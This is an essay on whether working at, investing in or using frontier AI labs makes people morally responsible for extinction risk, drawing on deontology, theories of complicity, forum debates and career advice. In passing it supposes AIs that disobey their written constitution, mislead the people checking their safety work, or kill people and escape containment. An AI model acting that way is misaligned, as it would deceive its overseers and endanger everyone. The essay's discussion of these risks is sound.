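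A lab can't escape blame for killings by its AI on the grounds that the AI acted by itself, just as a person who lets a tiger loose in a street can't leave the blame with the tiger. The lab has a better argument when the danger exists anyway. In the earlier example of a careful company that joins a race against a careless one, the overall risk falls from 30% to about 26.7%, provided that nobody hurries. A strict deontologist would still tell the careful company to stay out, because joining would make it the source of a 6.7% risk, while staying out would merely allow the 30% risk.

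### Averting a greater catastrophe

Some deontologists would let the careful company join. *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* describes a view it calls ex-ante deontology, which permits a person to break a moral constraint if doing so is in everyone's interests in expectation. Suppose six people are each inside a suitcase, and none of them knows which suitcase she is in. A runaway trolley is heading for five of the suitcases, and the sixth is on a bridge above the track. Pushing the sixth into the trolley's path would kill one person and save five, which cuts each person's chance of dying from five in six to one in six. The post reports that deontologists disagree about whether to push, and draws on a paper by Kowalczyk to argue that either answer creates serious problems for deontology.

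The careful company can say that it, too, is lowering everyone's risk. But this claim rests on the company's own opinion that it is more careful than its rivals and won't make them hurry, whereas anyone can count the suitcases. If its rivals do hurry, joining may make everyone less safe, and the argument then counts against joining.

Threshold deontology is the view that a prohibition holds unless breaking it would avert a large enough harm. A threshold deontologist might forbid killing one innocent person to save five, but allow it to save a million. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, explains that people find this attractive because absolutists have to let a moral catastrophe happen even if breaking a rule would certainly prevent it and nothing else would. Martin Smith notes that even Robert Nozick, a philosopher famous for his strict view of rights, allowed for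 exceptions to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

In the example, the careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 26.7% by joining the race. That averts about 267 million expected deaths, and few people would put the threshold higher than that. But joining a race is not certain to prevent a catastrophe, and there are other ways to try. The company has a two-in-three chance of losing, and it could campaign for regulation instead.

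The company would also be risking the catastrophe it hopes to avert, whereas in the usual cases someone does a limited wrong to prevent a much larger one. Firefighters sometimes start a small fire to stop a big one, but they know how fire behaves and can usually contain it. By contrast, Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Deaths from ageing and disease are a weaker reason to lift the ban, even though they would exceed almost any threshold based only on the number of deaths. Thousands of people die each year waiting for organ transplants, yet few threshold deontologists would let a surgeon kill healthy visitors for their organs.

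### An argument about racing

Two commenters on the forum LessWrong debated, under a post by Mikhail Samin, whether racing towards dangerous AI crosses a deontological line. One, who helps to run the site, called building a doomsday machine a far greater sin than murder and wanted all the labs to stop. The other didn't defend everything Anthropic does, but thought some plans like Anthropic's could be good, such as becoming a leading lab and using that position to push for better norms and regulation.

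The critic of racing gave partly consequentialist reasons for having a rule against it. People can't foresee all the effects of their actions, so they do better if they refuse to lie, steal or kill even when a particular case looks favourable. If a civilisation raced to its own destruction, "don't build the extinction machine" would in hindsight be the most natural place to have drawn the line. The defender answered that the rule's value then depends on whether it works. Refusing to murder someone normally leaves him alive, but if one lab refuses to race, another may kill everyone anyway.

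The critic replied that if several people are planning to murder Bob, nobody else may try to murder him first by a method slightly less likely to succeed. The defender instead compared the lab to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient, adding a new risk to lower the total. The critic pointed out that it would be wrong for the surgeon to do this without consent.

Neither comparison quite fits, because the labs, unlike the people after Bob, don't want anyone dead. A closer case would be several surgeons who are all about to operate on Bob while he is unconscious, each convinced that he is the most careful. If the best of them can't stop the others or wake Bob, it seems permissible for him to operate first. But the public can be asked, and a lab that hasn't tried to ask it, or to stop its rivals, can't use this excuse.

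The defender later suggested a general exception, under which it can be permissible for a person to add to the risk in some ways if there is a realistic chance that the disaster will happen anyway and she believes, even after allowing for her own biases, that she can make it less likely overall. Ordinary morality already has a similar exception for people in extreme situations. But this one would depend on builders correcting for their own biases, the ability they have most reason to doubt. The critic thought that someone who drops her principles when the stakes are high can't be trusted to follow them when it matters.

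The defender's best example was nuclear weapons. Holding them risks a nuclear winter, but the defender didn't think a country should give them up while its enemies keep theirs, and asked whether the critic's rule would require that. A deontologist who accepts nuclear deterrence does have to explain how it differs from building dangerous AI. One answer is that a frontier lab builds its systems in order to run them, while a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades in the hope of never using them. That hope was how Rotblat first justified working on the bomb.

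## When does a contribution make someone complicit?

On most theories, a person is complicit if she knowingly contributes to someone else's wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether her contribution has to change the outcome. Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to, or joining in, a wrong that others carry out. It could explain how an employee can act wrongly even when her own share of a risk is too small to break any rule about risk. If a company wrongs everyone by imposing a 10% chance of extinction, the people who help it may share responsibility for the whole 10%, much as a getaway driver shares responsibility for a robbery.

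People can be complicit only in wrongdoing, so if competition from worse developers justifies what a lab does, its staff aren't complicit. To compare the theories, suppose that competition doesn't justify it, and that a frontier lab wrongs people by risking their lives.

### Causing a wrong through someone else

In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) holds that an accomplice makes a difference to the world through somebody else. A man who pays a hitman to shoot his enemy causes a death, but only the hitman kills anyone. The hitman is the principal, who commits the wrong himself, and the client is his accomplice. Similarly, researchers at an AI company contribute to what the company does, and the company imposes the risk.

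Some accomplices seem to make no difference. Suppose a burglar uses a friend's tools but could easily have broken in without them. Gardner still counts the friend as an accomplice, because her tools helped with the burglary that took place. If they hadn't helped, she would only have tried to assist, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. Much of the research at any lab comes to nothing, and on this view a researcher whose ideas never help to improve a model hasn't become complicit through them, whatever she hoped.

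Gardner also answers the excuse that someone else would do the work. He discusses an arms dealer whose competitors would supply the same weapons on the same day. The dealer's sales prevent some of theirs, but the sales he prevents don't cancel the ones he makes. He can use the prevented sales to justify his own only if he deals in arms in order to prevent worse dealing, and an ordinary dealer trades for the money. Williams's chemist George would pass this test if he joined the weapons laboratory to slow it down. A researcher who joined a frontier lab for the salary, and only later noticed that her rival for the post was more reckless, would fail it.

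That seems right about blame but doubtful about permissibility. If her presence keeps out someone worse, the public is equally well off whatever her reasons were. Her motive affects what she deserves credit for, and perhaps how far to trust her when the facts change.

Under Gardner's theory, even people who refuse to help can be complicit. He thinks everyone should care about wrongdoing, whoever commits it, so a person can become an accomplice by failing to prevent a wrong. Such a failure usually doesn't make someone an accomplice, because people can control their own acts better than other people's. But a researcher who resigned and kept quiet about evidence that would have stopped a dangerous launch might still be complicit in it.

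### Taking part in a joint project

Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, argues that people can be accountable for a harm even if their own contribution made no difference to it. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when hundreds of aircraft started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. So many bombers took part that any one crew could probably have stayed home without saving anyone. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in the raid that caused it.

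They aren't all accountable in the same way, since the right response depends on a person's position and relation to the victims. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the airmen owed things like regret, remembrance, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. An airman would be morally defective if he didn't care what had happened because he personally hadn't changed the number of deaths.

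To have the intention to take part, a lab employee only needs to see her work as her part of what the lab's staff are doing together. Kutz also considers people who fail or refuse to see how their work fits into a collective harm. An engineer who thinks about the layout of a chatbot's menus but never about what the chatbot's revenue pays for might be one of them.

A New Zealand court case illustrates the difference between these two theories. A man named Larkin overheard people at a party planning to rob a liquor store and decided, without telling them, to keep watch outside, but he arrived after they had finished. Suppose he had arrived in time, but another lookout had shouted a warning just before he could. Larkin would have contributed nothing to the burglary. On Gardner's view he would have tried and failed to help, but on Kutz's he would be complicit, because he had attached himself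 to the crime. The researcher whose experiments all fail is in much the same position as Larkin in this hypothetical case.

*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* defends the causal requirement against Kutz. It argues that he moves too quickly from the claim that a harm didn't depend on someone's act to the claim that her act didn't help to cause it. If two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same moment, neither changes whether the victim dies, but it would be odd to say that neither helped to kill him. The paper also points to harms without a joint project, such as the warming caused by people who drive. If these drivers share responsibility for the warming, it can't be because they intended to take part in it, and only their emissions distinguish them from people who stay at home. A lab's customers are more like these drivers than like the airmen.

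### Grading the blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that complicity comes in degrees. Their book draws on experience of emergency medicine in war zones, where an aid agency may have to supply a warlord to feed the people he controls. They think someone is complicit if she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing to a wrong, even if she didn't want the wrong to happen or act jointly with the wrongdoer.

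*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives their formula for blame:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

- R is the person's responsibility, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and what she knew or should have known.
- B is the badness of the wrong.
- C is the size of her contribution, including how essential it was, how close it came to the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether she helped with the planning.
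- S is how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

Suppose the wrong has a badness of 1,000. A researcher who is fully responsible (R = 1), makes 1% of the contribution and doesn't share the wrongful purpose scores 1 × 1,000 × 0.01, or 10. A colleague who makes the same contribution but had less chance to learn about the danger (R = 0.5) scores 5. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint scores 0, since R is 0 for anyone who has no choice. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones, but the formula shows that a person can deserve blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose.

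Oddly, badness doesn't appear in the formula's second term, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's, unless S is already larger for worse purposes.

The formula handles replaceable workers better than simply asking whether they made a difference. A person who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin makes an essential contribution, because the murder wouldn't have happened without it. A back-up assassin who never fires makes only a potentially essential contribution, since the first assassin might have missed. Most lab employees' contributions are also potentially essential, because the lab would probably have found someone else but might not have.

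People who plan and carry out a wrong are co-principals, which is worse than being complicit. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* contrasts a researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm with consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The researcher contributes to later harm, while the consultants commit the harm themselves. By this standard, a lab's founders and chief executive would be co-principals.

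Lepora and Goodin think contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, but is still wrong in itself. Philosophers call this having dirty hands. Gardner instead considers a person's justification before classifying her as an accomplice, so someone with a good enough reason may not be complicit at all.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians classified helpers long before these philosophers did. According to Health Care Ethics USA, a person cooperates formally if she agrees with the wrongful act or the intention behind it, and materially if she contributes without agreeing with either. Church Life Journal's *How to Vaccinate Like a Catholic* says that formal cooperation is never permissible but that the rules for material cooperation are more flexible.

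Suppose a surgeon performs an operation that the Catholic Church forbids. A nurse who assists because she wants the operation to happen cooperates formally. An anaesthetist who disapproves but puts the patient to sleep contributes something essential. Cleveland Clinic's *Glossary of ERD Terms*, a guide to the rules for Catholic hospitals, calls this immediate material cooperation and counts it as wrong. A porter who delivers clean sheets to the ward contributes something inessential, so his cooperation is mediate, and he may have good reason to carry on. His cooperation is also remote, meaning it doesn't lead directly to the operation.

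The Vatican applied these distinctions to Covid vaccines whose makers had used cell lines descended from aborted foetuses. It held that the patient's cooperation with the abortion was remote, and that a danger as grave as the pandemic removed the duty to avoid such cooperation. Mominee and Bellocq (2023) defend this reasoning, although they admit its validity isn't obvious at first sight. A doctor who uses a frontier model to diagnose patients could give a similar defence. But her subscription helps fund the lab's future work, whereas the abortions had happened decades before the vaccines were made.

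### When each share is tiny

People often calculate an individual's responsibility by dividing the total harm by the number of contributors. Derek Parfit, in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in moral mathematics, shows how this can go wrong. A hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save them all. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. You ought to save the ten, because the miners will survive either way. Dividing the total would instead favor the platform, since you would get credit for a quarter of the rescue, or 25 lives.

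Judging each act only by its own effect can also mislead, since it would excuse both of the gunmen who fired at the same moment. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The set includes only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. At a lab, a few hundred leading researchers might be able to stop a dangerous project by all refusing to work on it. An accountant at the lab could then argue that he doesn't belong to the group.

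Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) argues that consequentialists can judge an act by its expected effects, without appealing to the set of acts it belongs to. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so every twenty-fifth customer triggers a new order. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens die. But a customer who doesn't know her place in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so she causes one death in expectation. Likewise, if a lab builds another data centre for every million new subscribers, each subscriber has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering its construction.

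Kagan's answer works well when a harm has a definite trigger. Julia Nefsky replied that some harms don't seem to have one. Adding one grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap, and in some cases of collective harm, perhaps no single contribution makes anyone worse off. Even when there is a trigger, a person can have evidence that total contributions are far from reaching it, which makes her expected effect much smaller than the average.

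In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky proposes another test. An act can help to bring about an outcome if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Once it can't fail for that reason, further acts are superfluous. She mainly has good outcomes in mind, such as limiting climate change together, but the same reasoning seems to apply to harms. If a lab might still fail to build superintelligence partly because too few good researchers join, each one who joins helps to bring superintelligence about, even if someone else would have taken the job.

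Kagan's method works better for extinction than for harms that come in degrees, such as slowly worsening pain. Nefsky's test matters most for a researcher who is so easy to replace that her expected effect is close to zero. It gives her a reason to still see herself as contributing, but it doesn't determine how heavily that reason should weigh against, say, her family's need for money.

### Five people and one lab

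Imagine five people who each believe that a lab's work carries a 10% risk of extinction. The first does pretraining research. The second works on detecting deception in models, which also makes the models easier to sell. The third builds the app customers use to access the models. The fourth owns some shares, and the fifth pays for a subscription.

| | Causal contribution | Joint intention | Graded blame | Catholic theology |
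|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining researcher** | Complicit if her work helps | Complicit even if it fails | High | Immediate, perhaps formal |
| **Safety researcher** | Complicit if she speeds up the lab without justification | Depends on which project she has joined | Low or moderate | Material, probably mediate |
| **Product engineer** | Complicit through revenue | Complicit | Moderate | Mediate material |
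| **Investor** | Depends on whether the lab gets the money | Doubtful for a small shareholder | Depends on the sum | Remote material |
| **Paying user** | Slightly | Not complicit | Very low | Remote material |

The theories all count a successful pretraining researcher as complicit and are generally most lenient toward the user. Parfit's set of acts would also include the researcher's work if she were one of the few hundred people whose joint refusal could stop the project.

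These theories differ most over the safety researcher. On Kutz's view, whether she is complicit depends on what she intends to take part in. She might see herself as a member of the lab, or as part of a wider effort to make AI safe who happens to be paid by the lab. A weakness of this theory is that people can describe their intentions however they like. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers a firmer test. It argues that someone can be complicit because her professional role depends on her employer's principles. If her job is to get each model ready for a launch date the company chose, she is working on the company's terms however she describes it. Kagan would ask only whether her work lowers the expected harm.

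A billionaire who backed the lab early, sat on its board and shaped its plans could be as involved as anyone who works there. An ordinary investor who buys shares when the lab first sells them gives it a little capital. One who buys them later pays another investor, and helps the lab only by slightly supporting the share price. He may profit from a wrong without having contributed much to it, and Gardner treats profiting from a wrong as a separate question from contributing to it.

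Small investors are also unlikely to know one another. Collins and de Haan's *Interconnected Blameworthiness* argues that members of a group become blameworthy for more of what the others do when they share intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge of what they are doing. This is much less true of scattered shareholders than of colleagues who openly discuss the danger. So Anthropic's candour about extinction, which many people admire, may make its staff answerable for more of one another's work. But Collins and de Haan distinguish how much a person is blameworthy for from how blameworthy she is, and think she mostly controls the second.

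Even a user's small contribution could carry a large expected harm. Suppose the lab earns $50 billion a year, and that year's work adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths. A $240 annual subscription is about one part in 208 million of the revenue. If the risk rises in proportion to revenue, the subscriber adds about 0.4 expected deaths a year, which is a lot of harm to accept for the use of a chatbot. But this estimate is probably far too high. Investors might make up any lost revenue, and the chips that answer her questions aren't training the next model. A heavy user might even cost the lab more than she pays.

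### A harm that may never happen

An accomplice normally helps with a wrong that somebody intends to commit. But nobody at the labs intends the catastrophe that AI researchers fear, and it may never happen.

If the wrong is the catastrophe itself, complicity depends on luck. Gardner holds that a person can't be an accomplice to something that doesn't happen, so if AI turns out well, nobody was complicit in a catastrophe. Criminal law sometimes avoids this result. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state laws, makes a person liable for trying to help with a crime that nobody goes on to commit. But she must have meant to promote the crime, and no lab employee means to promote extinction. English law has traditionally required only that an accomplice knew she was helping.

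The wrong is better described as imposing the risk. A lab commits this wrong when it trains and launches a dangerous system, whether or not anyone dies, just as the roulette player wrongs a stranger who survives. On this description, people at the lab do intend the wrongful act, though not the deaths it might cause.

The moral verdict on a contribution can depend on how the wrongful act is described. In Catholic theology, a pretraining researcher who would hate a catastrophe cooperates with it only materially. But if the wrongful act is building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and she wants her lab to do that, her cooperation is formal because she agrees with the act. A colleague who does the same work while hoping that a government will halt it might cooperate only materially. It would be strange if that hope made an otherwise forbidden job permissible.

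It also isn't always clear who the principal is. Gardner points out that a parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in without food kills the child, whereas a parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning her is at most complicit. If a terrorist uses a lab's model to design a pathogen, the terrorist is clearly the principal. If a superintelligence kills people on its own initiative, it might itself be the principal, if it can answer for its actions. Otherwise the lab is the principal, because there is no other killer between it and the victims. Who counts as the principal matters less for Lepora and Goodin, because they think an accomplice can deserve more blame than the person he helps. In one of their examples, a man forces another to shoot a woman by threatening the shooter's wife, and the man who makes the threat is more to blame than the shooter.

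### What a lab aims at

Comparisons with weapons scientists can mislead, because a bomb that destroys a city does what it was designed to do, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would defeat its developers' aims. A weapons scientist who wants the army to use his bomb on a city shares the aim of killing, so he cooperates formally and scores highly for shared purpose. Rotblat, who wanted a bomb only as a deterrent, falls between that scientist and the AI developers.

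This doesn't always favour the lab, because people working on a weapons programme can claim to be defending their country, and some killing in war may be justified, whereas nothing could justify human extinction. It also makes little difference to a consequentialist, or to Gardner, who holds that an accomplice needn't want the result.

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility for any use, including in war, that they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they never intended it. A man who throws a rock at someone's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. One of their examples is the software company Palantir's battlefield assistant, which used an open-source language model from EleutherAI, a group with no apparent interest in warfare.

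If developers are responsible for foreseeable uses by strangers, they are surely responsible for dangers they predict themselves. Trusilo and Danks add that developers can reduce their responsibility by trying to prevent the harm. They recommend testing what a system could do in a conflict, putting watermarks into models, and monitoring how people use them. These steps might help against misuse, but a lab would need something much stronger to guard against a loss of control. It might need a way to contain a superintelligence, for example, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

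### Should people stigmatise AI workers?

In 2025 a LessWrong commenter urged people who fear AI to stigmatise everyone who builds it, funds it or lobbies for it, including safety staff at the labs. He argued that people judge other people, not abstract risks. In his example, a mother denounces anyone who threatens her children and gets others to do the same, and if she doesn't, her neighbours will assume the threat isn't real. He wanted critics to call AI workers evil and ostracise them, but welcome back anyone who blew the whistle and joined the fight against superintelligence.

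A capabilities researcher at Anthropic replied that working at an AI lab requires a smaller moral failure than working for a tobacco company, though it could do much more harm. The first commenter answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He thought AI workers feel superior to tobacco workers mainly because campaigners have spent decades stigmatising tobacco and have hardly begun to do the same to AI.

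He has a point about expected deaths. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths, or a century of tobacco deaths at the present rate. Most smokers also choose to smoke, although many are addicted, while nobody has asked the public whether it accepts the risk from AI. On the other hand, AI might save lives by curing diseases, including those caused by smoking, while cigarettes do almost nothing for anyone's health.

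The Anthropic researcher mainly argued that most people at the labs don't believe their work is so harmful. He compared them to the people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century, who weren't unusually evil, whatever communism later led to. He accepted that some could be guilty of negligence or wilful ignorance. This is a reasonable defence of people who have examined the danger and sincerely doubt it, but it doesn't help someone who believes her own work raises the risk of extinction. The researcher himself relies on a different belief, that his capability work reduces the risk overall, though he thinks there is about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake.

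Others in the discussion wanted critics to condemn the work but not the worker. One cited a Talmud story in which a rabbi prays for the death of some local hooligans, and his wife tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. Staff have room to change their minds if a critic calls only their company's goal evil. Calling the staff themselves evil tends to end the conversation, and is hard to take back if the critic turns out to be wrong. The first commenter replied that AI safety experts had been talking politely to developers for a decade without slowing them down.

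It's unclear whether stigma would slow them down. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that the thread, in which people discussed the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, made him less willing to talk to its participants. But stigma could still work by putting off new recruits, even if it doesn't persuade people already at the labs. Bartling and Özdemir's experiment gives some support for this, since people didn't use the replacement excuse when a norm already condemned the act. However, stigma works best on people who care what the critics think, so it may drive out the staff who worry most about safety.

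Blanket stigma also treats everyone at a company alike, although two colleagues could score very differently on Lepora and Goodin's formula. The Anthropic researcher suggested criticising particular conduct, such as companies breaking commitments or people hiding their real beliefs to win favour. That would be fairer, but a sincere researcher who breaks no promises would escape criticism for building the dangerous system.

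Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, asked effective altruists not to criticise individuals for doing safety work at large labs, because outsiders rarely know their reasons. One commenter replied that the same rule would protect people who advertise cigarettes. Another had met an Anthropic developer at a party who worked on capabilities, put the chance of doom at 50%, and didn't seem to have thought much about safety. A third warned that a lab can easily label a job "safety" when its main result is more revenue. Critics therefore need to know what work a safety researcher does before they condemn or excuse her, and she should be willing to tell them.

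## Is it different to join in order to make the system safer?

It can be different, because someone who makes a dangerous system safer may leave everybody better off than if she had stayed away. But wanting to make it safer isn't enough. She has to reduce the danger by more than she adds to it by helping the lab, and a consequentialist would add that she has to do at least as much good as she could elsewhere.

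### Carlsmith's case for joining

When Carlsmith left for Anthropic in November 2025, he published a long defence of the move. The defence is unusual because it accepts so much of the case against the company. He sees a double-digit chance of catastrophe and thinks Anthropic itself could cause it. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world wouldn't yet let any company build superintelligence.

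He also doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan. He spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could, and it amounts to either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that people can control a superintelligence without first making rapid scientific advances. Otherwise they would have to get those advances from AIs that they have little experience with, that may be trying to mislead them, and whose work will get harder and harder to check. They also couldn't learn by trial and error, because the first serious error might kill everyone.

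Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. He acknowledges that most of the extinction risk probably comes from AIs that disobey such a document, and that getting an AI to comply with "do not take over the world" is much harder than writing it. But he argues that an AI could also do terrible damage by following a badly written instruction, as in the story of King Midas. He adds that the wording may affect how well training works, and that it matters for other dangers, such as someone using AI to seize power. He also thinks the work suits him.

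This case is reasonable, but it limits how much Carlsmith can hope to achieve. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and nine-tenths of it comes from disobedient AIs. Then even a perfect constitution could lower the risk only to 9%. That would still avert 80 million expected deaths, and he could claim a small share of the credit.

### Multiplying what a lab does

Carlsmith thinks that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever her institution is already doing. If the institution does more harm than good, she should expect to do more harm than good too. He thinks her own work can outweigh this if it pushes hard enough in a better direction.

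Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, an average of 2 in a million per employee. A safety researcher might help the lab a fifth as much as a typical colleague, by making its models more reliable and improving its reputation, and so add 0.4 in a million. If her research also lowers the risk by 1 in a million, her net effect is to lower it by 0.6 in a million, even though the lab as a whole raises it. Carlsmith warns people in her position to allow for bias when they estimate such effects.

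He doesn't think Anthropic is harmful overall, although he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier lab can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish what it finds, and show competitors what good practice looks like. Governments may take its warnings more seriously than an outsider's. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that he should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since some might be making OpenAI safer. He is also wary of any hope that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business, which is a large concession because the most valuable thing a lab could do might be to stop.

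Carlsmith thinks working at Anthropic could be permissible even if the company is harmful. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers worse, and he thinks they are right to do it, both because of the likely results and because they break no moral constraint. He has the same intuition about people at Anthropic, including Hubinger. This is the weakest part of his case, because someone who knows and admires a lab's safety researchers will find it hard to believe that they are doing wrong. Carlsmith says only that his conclusion follows if the intuition is reliable. Even then, it would show only that it is permissible for some people to work at a harmful lab, which is all he claims.

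### Could he do more by restraining the labs?

One reader commented that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. The reader suggested working instead as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator for an international treaty that would restrain Anthropic and every other lab. Another commenter replied that Carlsmith wasn't rationalising, and that he gave the arguments different weights.

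The suggestion is a strong challenge because it holds even if his work at Anthropic is useful, as long as campaigning would be more useful.

Carlsmith strongly supports what he calls capability restraint, meaning coordinated and enforceable limits on frontier development. But he thinks restraint mostly gives safety researchers more time, so somebody still has to do the research. He also thinks it would be reckless to rely on a very long pause that may never happen. He adds that people inside a lab can help bring about restraint, for example by getting the lab to share evidence of danger or support regulation.

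These are good reasons for some people not to campaign, but they don't show that Carlsmith is one of them. He says most of his doubt is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and he chooses not to explain his thinking on that. So his post defends safety jobs at labs in general better than it defends his own. If most people who fear AI already work on safety inside labs, the next person probably adds more by doing something else. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's safety talent, and accepts that he is making this worse.

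Joining needn't rule out campaigning later. Public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon left Anthropic, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. A lobbyist with the same opinions would probably have attracted far less attention. But this is an argument for joining and then leaving, and it works only for the first few people who do it.

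### Four reasons to join, and who has them

In *Debate*, Ben Pace and Lawrence Chan argued about whether it is ethical to work at a company that advances AI capabilities. They assigned the sides at random and spent under two hours looking for the best arguments, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion. Pace had to defend joining, and he granted from the start that these companies risk human extinction. He offered four grounds:

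- A person has a concrete way to prevent the catastrophe. Some engineers on the Manhattan Project, for example, had good reason to think they could make the bomb safer to handle. With a mechanism that specific, Pace thought even a 10% chance of success would be enough.
- She can limit the damage from inside, and perhaps resign dramatically when something especially bad happens. Pace thought most well-meaning people overestimate their ability to resist corruption.
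- She is senior enough to change how the public sees the danger. He could imagine endorsing a rival lab worth tens of billions of dollars if one of its leaders kept telling the world that its technology would kill everyone and that somebody must stop it.
- She keeps some power out of worse hands, even though she can't yet see how to use it well. Pace was reluctant about this one. If half of all Nazis had secretly opposed Nazism and stayed for this reason, they would have been making a terrible mistake. He suggested that opponents of a project should never supply as much as 5% of its resources.

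Chan replied that these grounds apply to almost nobody who cites them. Few recruits have a concrete mechanism in mind, and money and status draw in far more people than the ethical case could justify. People who hope to gain power and use it later tend to keep waiting for a better moment. Chan said there were no examples of the honest executive, because nobody could build a ten-billion-dollar lab while talking like that.

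He allowed an exception for researchers who need access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or more computing power than they could get elsewhere. The lab would also have to give them real academic freedom, and they would have to be immune to money and peer pressure, though labs tend to hire agreeable people. He thought practically nobody met all these conditions.

By the end they nearly agreed that joining could be right in principle but rarely was in practice. Chan guessed that of the thousands who had joined a lab citing safety, fewer than ten fitted any of Pace's grounds. If that is roughly right, a person's confidence that she qualifies is very weak evidence that she does. Suppose 10 people in 2,000 qualify, and everyone has a 90% chance of judging her own case correctly. Nine of the ten will think they qualify, but so will 199 of the others, so only about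 4% of those who think they qualify will be right.

Chan's guess looks too low, though. A security engineer who stops criminals or foreign governments from stealing a model reduces the danger in a concrete way, and the large labs surely employ more than ten such people in total. His remark about honest executives is also out of date. By September 2026, both Hubinger and Amodei were speaking openly about the danger. Neither asked the public to shut his company down, as Pace's imaginary executive would, but it turned out that a person could speak frankly about extinction and still run a very valuable lab.

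Pace and Chan disagreed more about what else people could do. Pace guessed that the labs employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and didn't think independent organisations had room for nearly that many. He thought most would have to "go home", meaning take an ordinary job at another technology or trading company. Chan was more optimistic about outside research, and noted that organisations such as METR struggled to hire. If Pace is right about a particular researcher's prospects, a safety job is her best option as long as it does some good overall, whereas if Chan is right, it has to do more good than the useful work she could do elsewhere.

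Chan also questioned the point of calling something ethical when it is right only in rare cases, because people use contrived exceptions to justify terrible things. Pace thought it useful to know where the boundary is, partly so that people can notice when they are far from it.

### Advice to jobseekers

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives career advice job by job, and its overall verdict is "it's complicated". It recommends some work on alignment, on policies for releasing models safely, and on protecting models from theft. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and human resources as well as research on larger or more efficient models, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to bring transformative AI closer, though it allows exceptions.

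80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice about working at leading AI labs. When it first published its guide, it thought the labs seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, and it listed the chance to shape a lab's approach among the attractions of working there. By the time it revised the guide in August 2024, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman for alleged dishonesty and been forced to take him back, and several senior safety researchers had left the company, reportedly because it hadn't given them the computing power it had promised. The revised guide says that wanting to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining.

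Some people take capability jobs to gain skills and contacts that they can later use for safety. An anonymous expert quoted in the guide noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only a six-thousandth. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people could use it to justify unethical work, but doesn't reject it completely. But if those 6,000 people together added ten percentage points to the risk of extinction, each person's equal share would be 1 in 60,000, or about 133,000 expected deaths. A researcher's later safety work would have to make up for that, and she might never move into safety.

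*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the answer to whether to work at a frontier lab is always "No". It argues that a lab's main product is research that hastens the arrival of superhuman machines, and that no lab is on track to make such machines safe. For most software engineers, this advice has much the same result as that of 80,000 Hours, which would also advise against most of the jobs on offer. The advice differs for an engineer who could get one of the few security or safety roles.

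80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and in 2024 a critic on the same forum called on it to stop listing jobs at OpenAI. The critic cited the company's broken promise of computing power, Altman's alleged dishonesty with the board, and agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company. The critic thought a few people with a clear plan and strong nerves might still do good there, but that a job board would send others who had neither.

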